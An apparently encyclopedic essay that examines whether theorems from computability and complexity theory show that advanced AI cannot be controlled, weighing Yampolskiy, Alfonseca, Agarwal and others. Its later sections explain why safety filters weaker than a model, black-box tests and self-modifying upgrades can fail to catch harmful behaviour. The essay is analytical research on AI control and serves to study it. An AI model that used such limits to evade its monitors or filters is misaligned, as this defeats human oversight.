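# Whether limits on controlling advanced AI should shape AI policy and research priorities

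## What it means to say advanced AI cannot be controlled

The AI control problem is how to keep people able to direct, correct and stop artificial intelligence systems as those systems grow more capable. Researchers who work on it usually assume it can be solved. A smaller group argues that it can't, at least for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. Some of them cite theorems from logic and computer science. People have variously concluded from these theorems that governments should prohibit such AI, that engineers should design something else, that such abstract results matter little to real machines, or that there is no point in working on control at all.

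Whether any of these conclusions follows depends heavily on two words, "control" and "impossible", and writers on the subject use both in several senses.

### Control and its four kinds

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) say that system A controls system B when A can influence B to bring about the outcomes A wants. They point out that control in this sense does not guarantee safety, because people often want unsafe things.

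*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) lists four kinds of control, which differ in how much the machine interprets a command. It illustrates them with a passenger in a self-driving car who calls out "Please stop the car!"

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: the car applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
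- Aligned control: the car works out that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car never waits for the order. It stops at the gym, because it has concluded that the passenger could use a workout.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nothing on this scale gives people both safety and control, because a machine that takes orders literally will carry out dangerous ones, while a machine that decides for itself what is good for people takes that decision away from them. Implicit and aligned control give up some of one to get some of the other. He counts the machine's interpretation of an order as a loss of control, which is open to doubt. A passenger who shouts "stop" and is driven to the rest stop she was hoping for would not normally complain that she had lost control of the car,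 and by the outcome-based definition she had not. Part of the disagreement over whether AI is controllable is therefore about which of the four kinds should count as control.

Later writers have mostly settled on the middle of the scale. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The paper calls aligned control "intention-based control" to avoid confusion with alignment.

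Alignment differs from control: an AI system is aligned when it acts in accordance with the intentions or values it is meant to serve. According to Uuk and colleagues, alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, since safety measures might hold a misaligned system in check. *Position* (2026), which argues for controllability as a research goal in its own right, says that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability concerns whether explicit authority still works on the system when that default proves insufficient, contested or unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a similarly modest definition of control, the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Control in this sense is closer to being able to stop a system than to being able to direct it, so a proof that nobody can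 direct a system to every outcome they want would not show that nobody can stop it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticize much of the literature for never defining control. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, rather than as having control over something. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. Control in this sense comes in degrees and always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level. People can lose it to AI far below superintelligence, for instance when fabricated evidence overwhelms the courts, and they might keep it without commanding AI systems directly.

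The impossibility theorems are about control over a machine. Even if nobody can control that machine, concluding that humanity loses control of its future requires further premises, including that somebody builds the machine and lets it act on the world.

### How to read an impossibility result

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can achieve a stated goal under stated assumptions. When such a result misleads, the fault is usually in the assumptions. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (Lipton, 2009), an essay by a computer scientist, gives the example of trisecting an angle. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with straightedge and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. The proof is correct, but the task becomes possible if the straightedge has two marks on it. Lipton also recalls a paper from the early 1900s, whose citation he had lost, that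 used careful physics to argue that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The argument tacitly assumed that a rocket's mass stays constant, but a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel.

Wantzel's theorem is true but narrower than the slogan "nobody can trisect an angle", whereas the rocket proof relied on a premise that doesn't hold for rockets. Lipton's advice, which applies to both cases, is that anyone who learns that no method of type X solves a problem should look hard at methods outside X and check whether X really includes everything a determined person might try.

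With AI, the range of the result needs as much care as its assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that it is undecidable whether a program will harm humans. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, and here the inputs are all possible programs together with all possible data. Put the other way round, whatever checking procedure P someone proposes, there is at least one program S that P misjudges or never finishes judging:

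for every P there is an S such that P fails on S.

This is a long way from

for every S, S is unsafe.

An undecidability theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It does not show that any one program defeats every checker, because different checkers may fail on different programs. Alan Turing's proof, from which such theorems derive, shows that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually halt. But as Lipton observes, a program whose loops all have fixed bounds must halt, and this is often easy to see. Yampolskiy gives a similar example for control. People can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and he calls it fully controllable, explainable and safe. Undecidability therefore leaves open whether engineers could build a particular system along with a good argument that it is safe.

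Undecidability may not be limited to contrived cases. A mathematician who works on tilings objected in a comment on Lipton's essay that people in that field run into it regularly. We cannot tell from the theorem how closely a superintelligence would resemble the tic-tac-toe program or the hard tiling problems.

Yampolskiy also narrows the range by studying only what he takes to be the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that whoever solves the hardest version can handle the easier ones. This is a good reason to look for a solution there, but not an impossibility result, since the easier versions might be solvable even if the hardest is not. He leaves average and easy cases to future work and asks for a clear boundary between controllable and uncontrollable systems, which nobody has yet drawn.

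The claim also depends on the standard a control method must meet to count as a success. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility results based on the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but not a very high probability of it. In their survey's table of theorems, they mark the uncontrollability of AI as "not rigorous" and "under degenerate conditions", presumably because part of the argument relies on orders like "Disobey!", which no machine could consistently follow. This is a considerable concession, since the uncontrollability result is Yampolskiy's own.

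### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that advanced AI is uncontrollable may mean that no possible design for a superintelligence would be controllable. Yampolskiy holds this view. He writes that the problem with looking for a safe design is that "no such design is possible; it doesn't exist", rather than that people may fail to find it in a vast space of designs. If he is right, more time and talent will never produce a controllable superintelligence, though they may still make AI safer than it would otherwise be.

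People who say advanced AI cannot be controlled may instead mean that a controllable superintelligence could exist but nobody could certify it. A certificate here is a verdict that a system is safe, from a procedure meant to guarantee that such verdicts are correct. Alfonseca and colleagues show only a weaker version of this claim, that no procedure gives correct verdicts for all programs. The stronger version, that no superintelligence could ever earn a certificate, needs a separate argument. Even if the stronger version were true, a perfectly safe machine could exist, but its makers would be unable to prove to a regulator, or to themselves, that it was safe.

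People who say advanced AI cannot be controlled may instead mean that a solution exists but people will not find it soon enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on what he called Friendly AI, thought in 2008 that the problem was more likely "solvable but no one will get around to solving it in time", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He remarked elsewhere that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances given 200 years and no penalty for failure. In 2022 he was far gloomier about the outcome but still thought the problem solvable in principle. In *AGI Ruin*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he denies that anything in his argument is "impossible in principle" and imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains the simple ideas that actually work.

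Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky both expect the attempt to control superintelligence to go badly, but they disagree about whether control is possible. Yampolskiy argues that no design would work, while Yudkowsky thinks a textbook explaining a working design could exist. This matters for policy because a delay is worth much more to someone who believes there is a solution to find.

In his 2008 essay *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky noticed that people use "impossible" to mean either "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that". A perpetual motion machine made of gears is impossible in the first sense, because people understand gears. Yudkowsky had early on dismissed Friendly AI as obviously hopeless in the second sense, but after some years of work he came to see it as extremely difficult instead.

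Yampolskiy takes up the distinction and says he is seeking proof. He acknowledges that the earlier statements he collected, from both believers in uncontrollability and optimists, lack proof or rigor. But his own case mixes the two senses. The paradox of "Disobey!" is an attempt at proof. He also remarks that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can indefinitely control a more intelligent one, which means that nobody has seen a way to do it. That may be a good reason to worry, but unlike a theorem, it could be overturned by a new idea.

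### From Wiener to Yampolskiy

The worry is much older than the proofs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener cited the writer Samuel Butler's earlier prediction that machines might take over the control of mankind. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training.

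Wiener's main concern was speed. He accepted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they make, but feared that by the time they knew enough to switch it off, the damage might already be done. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really desire. He also saw a conflict in wanting a servant both clever and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He did not prove these claims formally or present them as theorems.

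Researchers, including Alfonseca and colleagues in 2016, produced the theorems by applying the theory of computation to the question. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) then gathered arguments from several disciplines for the view that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He followed it with a survey with Brcic in 2021 and a long journal version of the argument in 2022. In the journal version, he reports finding no earlier academic publication devoted to whether the control problem is solvable. Much of that paper consists of quotations from other fields, which he admits he had to cherry-pick. The quotations show that many related limits exist, but they do not by themselves show that these limits together make AI uncontrollable.

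When Yampolskiy wrote, the systems he was concerned with were still far off. In December 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories, which also hold stronger models that they have not released. The published evidence on loss of control lags well behind these models. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, not that the danger is small. Theorems do not become outdated in this way, which is part of their appeal to people who must make decisions about systems that nobody has tested yet.

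But people can accept the same proof of a limit on control and still draw different conclusions about which systems the law should allow and which research deserves money. Yampolskiy takes his result as a reason to consider bans and to spend more on safety research, and he warns researchers against treating it as an excuse to give up. A finance ministry could use the same result to justify cutting the research budget, since it makes little sense to fund a search for something that does not exist. A developer could argue that no law should require a guarantee that nobody can give. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought that a finding of impossibility would help countries and companies agree not to build dangerous systems, because no one wants to build an unaligned AI.

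## What undecidability and self-reference proofs show

Most of the theorems people cite to argue that AI can't be controlled build on a result about ordinary computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936. The later proofs replace his question, "does this program ever stop?", with "does it do harm?" or "will it still be safe after an upgrade?"

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually halt and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program will halt on that input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day or never.

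The usual proof that no such procedure exists starts by assuming that there is one, called H. A programmer could then write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H's answer is yes and halts at once if it is no. When the programmer runs D on its own text, D loops if H's answer is that D halts, and halts if H's answer is that D loops. H is wrong in either case, so no procedure can be right about every program.

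In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a short proof. It starts with a behavior q that has the property and assumes that a program that never answers lacks it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, one can write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves like q. The new program has the property if M halts, but lacks it if M runs forever, because it then never answers. A perfect checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If a program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

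Rice's theorem applies to a program's behavior, not its text. Anyone can check whether a program's description has more than 100 states by counting them. Gumbau Mezquita, a researcher at the University Jaume I in Spain, classes safety as undecidable because it depends on what a system does. That is right, but features of a program's text can guarantee features of its behavior. For example, a program that contains no instruction for sending data will never send any.

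### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), which is supposed to return "true" if running program R on input D, which represents the state of the world, would harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise. The paper models the act of harming humans very simply, as an instruction called HarmHumans() that takes a finite time to carry out.

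They then build a program called HaltHarm from any program T and input I:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

The first step hurts nobody, because T is an abstract machine with no connection to the outside world. The second step happens only if the first one ends. So

HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans if and only if T halts on I.

A Harm function that worked for all programs could be used to decide, for every program T and input I, whether T halts on I. No procedure can do that, so no such Harm function exists.

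The theorem rules out a checker that is sound, complete and always reaches a verdict. A checker is sound if it never passes an unsafe program, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. A checker that blocks every program is sound. So is one that passes only programs without a HarmHumans() instruction, at least in this model, and it passes many programs. It is incomplete because it rejects HaltHarm(T, I) even when T runs forever and the program is harmless. Someone whose main fear is catastrophe could accept an incomplete checker, provided that it still passes some programs worth running.

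To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, and so can run any program it is given. They also assume that the state of the world can contain any such program and that the machine's programming language includes HarmHumans(). They think this generality is unavoidable if people want machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

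This assumption is not enough to make a machine one of the hard cases. A machine that runs whatever code it receives, displays the result, and never calls HarmHumans() meets every condition in the assumption and harms nobody in the model. To be a hard case, a machine must also let the outcome of arbitrary code decide whether it does harm. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made a related objection when the journal version came out. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), it argued that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that even an AI that surpasses people at all their usual tasks would not need to. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that people can therefore carry out any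 program, but that which ones they do carry out follows some logic.

Alfonseca and colleagues draw the fairly modest practical conclusion that people will have to accept approximate solutions, with at best an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. That limit applies only to a checker that has to judge every program, so a team that has proved one program safe doesn't have to accept an error rate for it.

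### Whether safety survives an upgrade

A system that rewrites its own code raises a further problem, because a safety certificate for one version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita models an upgrade as a computable rule Φ that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next. He requires the result to depend only on what the old version computes, not on how its code is written. He also requires that at least one safe program have an unsafe successor, and that a program that never answers, which he counts as unsafe, stay unsafe after the upgrade.

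His theorem is that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its safety status stays the same under Φ. Like safety itself, keeping the same status under Φ is a property of what a program computes. The silent program has this property and the safe program with the unsafe successor lacks it, so the property is non-trivial and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if people already know that the current one is. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the upgrade deletes its answers to all inputs except zero. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so the only difficulty is finding out whether the current version is safe. Anyone who already knows that it is can predict, without any analysis, that the next version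 will be unsafe.

The conclusion does hold for other upgrade rules. Suppose that a program is safe if it answers every input and never outputs 100, and that each upgrade adds one to all its outputs. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that, on input n, runs T on I for n steps and outputs 99 if T has halted by then, and 101 if it hasn't. This program is provably safe because it always outputs either 99 or 101. Its upgraded version outputs 100 on some input exactly when T halts on I. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every program known to be safe, whether the upgrade will be safe.

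The same rule refutes the paper's stronger claim that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. A program could output 101 on every input, its next version 102, the one after that 103, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet all its future versions are clearly safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if engineers limit the system to a small set of changes that cannot destroy the property, though he says this sacrifices generality.

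He also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. But his proof assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself. With a supervisor whose code is fixed, no one would have to predict its later versions, although Rice's theorem would still apply if it had to judge every possible program.

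Another argument about successors uses self-reference more directly. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, illustrates this with an imaginary AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the results will be good and has to design Deep Thought 2.0. Deep Thought 1.0 cannot conclude that 2.0's actions will be good just because 2.0 also acts only on proofs. It would first have to prove that whatever 2.0 proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents this if 2.0 uses the same proof system or a stronger one. This is a real obstacle to one way of trusting a successor, but it leaves others open, such as designing a successor that reasons in a weaker system, or proving directly that a particular piece of its code never does a particular thing.

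### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy uses self-reference to argue against the possibility of controlling AI. He draws on the ancient paradox of the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. He imagines giving the order "Disobey!" to an AI under explicit control, meaning one that follows orders literally. If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. Yampolskiy concludes that the AI is uncontrolled in both cases. He distinguishes this order from one such as "draw a four-sided triangle", which a machine merely cannot fulfill.

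Brcic and Yampolskiy, who accept the result only under degenerate conditions in their survey, add that the argument applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human. It even applies to self-control, since a person can order herself to disobey. They call this counterintuitive and take it as a sign that explicit control needs more careful formal work.

It would be odd to conclude from the paradox that no officer controls any soldier and no adult controls herself.

 

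The order also doesn't describe any outcome that the person giving it wants. If control means being able to bring about the outcomes one wants, a machine that replies that the order makes no sense and waits for the next one has not reduced anyone's control.

The paradox covers only explicit control, but Yampolskiy's wider claim covers all four kinds. For delegated control, he argues that a superintelligence with better values than ours would have to impose them on us or replace us with people who share them. This is an argument about values, and someone who thinks people can take good advice without losing control of their lives will not accept it. The survey leaves the status of the other three kinds to further research.

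### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy has also argued that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter agent will do, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that someone who could always foresee the agent's decisions could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the agent, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is smarter.

Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. They ask how much predictability would be sufficient. In chess, a weak player cannot foresee the moves of a program that beats everyone in the world, or she could play as well as it does. But she can predict that it will beat her, and that all its moves will be legal, because its programmers wrote it to choose only among legal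 moves. To keep a machine within limits, people need predictions like the one about legal moves, which tell them what the machine will never do. The proof does not address these predictions, though it also gives no reason to think they will be as easy to make as in chess.

### A worked example: the busy beaver

Attempts to answer an undecidable question help show what undecidability leaves open. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules with one row for each of its internal states. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a game that compares all the machines with n states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a blank tape. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps any of them takes.

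No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem, because anyone could run an n-state machine for S(n) steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt.

When the preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* appeared in 2016, mathematicians knew the busy beaver values only for Turing machines with up to four states. The longest-running five-state machine known to halt, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues used this to illustrate how hard containment would be, since a superintelligence is far more complicated than the five-state machines mathematicians had been unable to settle.

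*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. Radó had called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963. Allen Brady, who published the solution to that case twenty years later, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. An online collaboration finished the proof in 2024, and most of its contributors had no academic affiliation.

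The collaboration started with nearly 17 trillion possible rule tables and cut these to 181,385,789 machines by leaving out duplicates and rules that never come into play. They then wrote programs called deciders, each of which settles a large family of machines and may leave the rest undecided. Most deciders look for a set of situations that the machine starts in and cannot leave, and in which it never halts. One could prove a system safe in the same way, by showing that it never leaves a set of harmless situations. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line, verified the whole proof. Turing's theorem rules out a decider that works for every machine, but the collaboration only had to settle a finite set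 of them.

The six-state case is much harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the value as unsolved, partly because of a machine called Antihydra. Its behavior depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2. Antihydra halts only if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the probability of this below one in 10^224,000,000, but they expect a proof to be very difficult because the question resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture. Antihydra is therefore an example of a machine whose behavior people can be practically certain of without having a proof.

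It can be easier to settle whether a larger machine halts than whether a smaller one does. Researchers have built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof of 17 million lines, as Romero (2026) describes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. This machine therefore never halts, but the value of S(744) is as far out of reach as before, because finding it would require determining whether every machine of that size halts.

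The usual tools of mathematics are not always enough to prove that a machine runs forever. For example, a 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Stronger axioms could prove it, but one would then have to trust those axioms.

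### From all programs to one system

Whether a single program does harm on a single input is never undecidable in the technical sense. The answer is yes or no, so one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" or "print no", is correct. The difficulty is finding out which one. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

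Public accounts of the research often blur this difference. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the journal article, said that no single algorithm can determine whether "an AI would produce harm to the world". A reader could easily take this to mean that nobody can ever determine it for any AI. Haider goes further, arguing that incompleteness, the halting problem and several other limits together prove that containment is impossible. But she defines complete control as full prediction of an AI's actions together with compliance in all possible scenarios, and an AI could comply in all scenarios without being fully predictable, as the chess program does.

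Alfonseca told the reporter Yuan (2021) that an AI with human-level abilities would be equivalent to a person, so we can ask whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. Presumably it isn't, and societies rely on people anyway. Whether they could rely on a superintelligence in the same way depends on how much damage it could do when control fails, which we can't determine from computability theory.

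The 748-state machine shows that a particular system could be safe without anyone being able to prove it from the usual axioms, but its designers built it to have this feature. AI designers can instead aim for a program they can reason about, such as one that always halts, though they may not succeed. CSER, which rejects the claim that prediction is impossible in principle, warns that real AI programs can be complex enough to have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. Gumbau Mezquita, who thinks the theorems matter a great deal, accepts that whether a deployed system ever violates a property its verifier has certified is an empirical question about that system.

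## Limits on testing, verifying and filtering finite systems

The language models people use are finite because they take in a limited amount of text and store their numbers to a limited precision. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, points out that such models are not Turing-complete in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires. In principle, a model could therefore be checked by running it on every possible input. This is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) allows 10^500 different prompts of just 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

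A checker of finite systems therefore needs a shortcut, and most of the remaining theorems are about which shortcuts exist.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

The standard results concern ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so for any input every unit is either on or off. If no unit switches between on and off as the input varies, the output is a linear function of the input. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), verifying such a network reduces to linear programming, which computers do quickly. But 300 units that do switch have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, and a mistake may occur in only one of them.

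Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a simple linear condition. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve this problem in every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) gives a short argument of the same type. Suppose a system's inputs are the possible values of a logical formula's true-or-false variables, and the system acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is then safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. A fast and perfect safety checker could therefore quickly recognize formulas that are always true, which is a coNP-complete problem, the counterpart of an NP-complete one. Showing that a system has no bad inputs may take a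 very long time, even though a single bad input is enough to show that it is unsafe.

Making a network small does not make verification much easier. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks only four units wide that take a single number between 0 and 1 as input, though it is easy at a width of one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds strong hardness results for networks with a single hidden layer, even if the weights are small and mostly zero. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) counts against the idea that hard networks are rare exceptions that would become easy to verify if their weights changed slightly. These results do not show that networks trained on real data are hard to verify. *Parameterized Hardness* leaves that question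 open, along with which natural assumptions would make verification easy.

Undecidability comes back if a network can run for as long as it likes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers a network that takes its own last output as its next input, and asks roughly how bad the output can get. The difficulty depends on the time limit T:

- If the running time of the checker may grow with T itself, the problem is NP-hard.
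- If it may grow only with the number of digits in T, the problem is NEXP-hard, which means that it takes exponential time in the worst case whether or not P = NP.
- If there is no time limit, the problem is undecidable.

An AI agent that works in a loop for days is more like this network than like a classifier that answers once, so limiting how long it runs between checks may help, even if the limit is generous.

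Engineers still verify neural networks, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes two approaches. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has settled them all, which can take exponential time. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simpler, conservative approximation, which is fast but leaves some safe networks without a certificate. Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most recent competition. The tools need a precise condition to check, such as "the output is at least 0.5 for every point in this square". Nobody has written "does not help anyone build a weapon" in that form, and a faster verifier would still need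 such a condition.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal combines the hardness of verification with a limit on testing to derive a trilemma: no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and fast at once, though any two are possible together. The verifier Marabou is sound and complete for linear conditions but can take exponential time. Tools that compute cautious bounds are sound and fast but incomplete. A procedure that certifies every system is complete and fast but not sound, and it has no practical use. Agarwal puts benchmark scores and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, in this last category because they measure a stand-in for alignment and may pass a misaligned system.

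A small example illustrates the limit on testing. Each system has a parameter θ between 0 and 1, takes an input x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not. They differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries no input in that interval cannot tell them apart. A tester who must never accept a misaligned system then has to reject the aligned one too.

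Agarwal turns this into a number. If a tester tries n inputs, these divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which is 1/(n + 1) wide or wider. Suppose that the cut-off between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that interval. The systems on either side of it behave identically in every test, so a sound tester rejects the aligned half as well, and the range of wrongly rejected systems has a width of at least

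1 / (2(n + 1)).

For nine tests this is 0.05. If the tests are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the cut-off is 0.05, the tester has to reject every aligned system.

However, anyone who can read the parameter can settle the matter without running any tests, because 0.04 is less than 0.05. Agarwal's definitions allow this, because a verification procedure receives the system itself and counts as fast if it finishes in polynomial time. But the proof assumes that a fast procedure only tries inputs, and that two systems which respond identically must get the same verdict. Those assumptions hold for black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, but not for a verifier that reads the weights, as the bound-computing tools do.

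The trilemma still holds if P ≠ NP, because the hardness of verification alone then rules out a procedure with all three properties. Agarwal also claims that the limit on testing would remain even if P = NP, but the proof does not show this for a verifier with access to the weights.

The formula overstates the difficulty of testing even for black-box testers. It relies on a cut-off chosen after the tests, but real testers usually know beforehand what standard they are testing for. In the example, one test at x = 0.05 gives the right verdict on every system except the one whose θ is exactly 0.05. The formula also assumes that the tester fixes all the inputs in advance. A tester who chooses each input based on the previous answers can halve the uncertainty with each test, and after nine tests knows θ to within 1/512.

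Agarwal also tested a real network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A fast, sound tool certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive on those covering 64% or more. Agarwal interprets the missing certificate for the whole square as the gap that the theorem guarantees, but the theorem guarantees no such gap here. The 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, on each of which the output is linear, so a complete verifier could check them all almost instantly. The network had also reached only 95% accuracy, so its output may fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square, in which case no sound tool could certify the whole square.

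The argument does establish a limit on what people can learn about a model by only sending it prompts and reading the replies. As Yao states it, for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails catastrophically on an input nobody tried. Testers can still estimate how often a system fails on inputs like the ones they try. If a million randomly chosen tests produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below about three in a million. This estimate doesn't help if an attacker searches for a dangerous input.

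### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers who cannot certify a model often add a filter, a separate program that screens the model's prompts or responses. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some language models, there are harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter has no access to the model's weights and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can open without doing a certain amount of computation. The paper also proves a similar limit for filters on responses, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but only when it is hard to judge whether a response is harmful.

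Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe and that auditors should have access to a model's internals. The theorem shows only that some models defeat such filters, and it does not establish how much misuse a filter would stop in practice. Still, a filter-maker who cannot look inside a model cannot know whether it is one of those models. Giving auditors access is sensible for the same reason, though the theorem does not show that access would be enough, and verification is hard even for someone who has all the weights.

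The result on prompts also depends on the filter being much weaker than the model. This is often true today because a filter as large as the model would add cost and delay, but a developer could choose to spend more on a stronger filter.

### A checker that is never wrong

If weak checkers miss things, people might hand the checking to an AI system at least as capable as they are. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a limit on this approach in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, showing that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) under their strict definitions. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

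The proof uses a program much like the one in Turing's argument. In the simplest version, the program G runs the AI system A on the question of whether G always halts. If A answers yes, G loops forever. Otherwise, G halts at once. If A is safe, it cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false, and so G halts. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G halts, although A can never give that answer.

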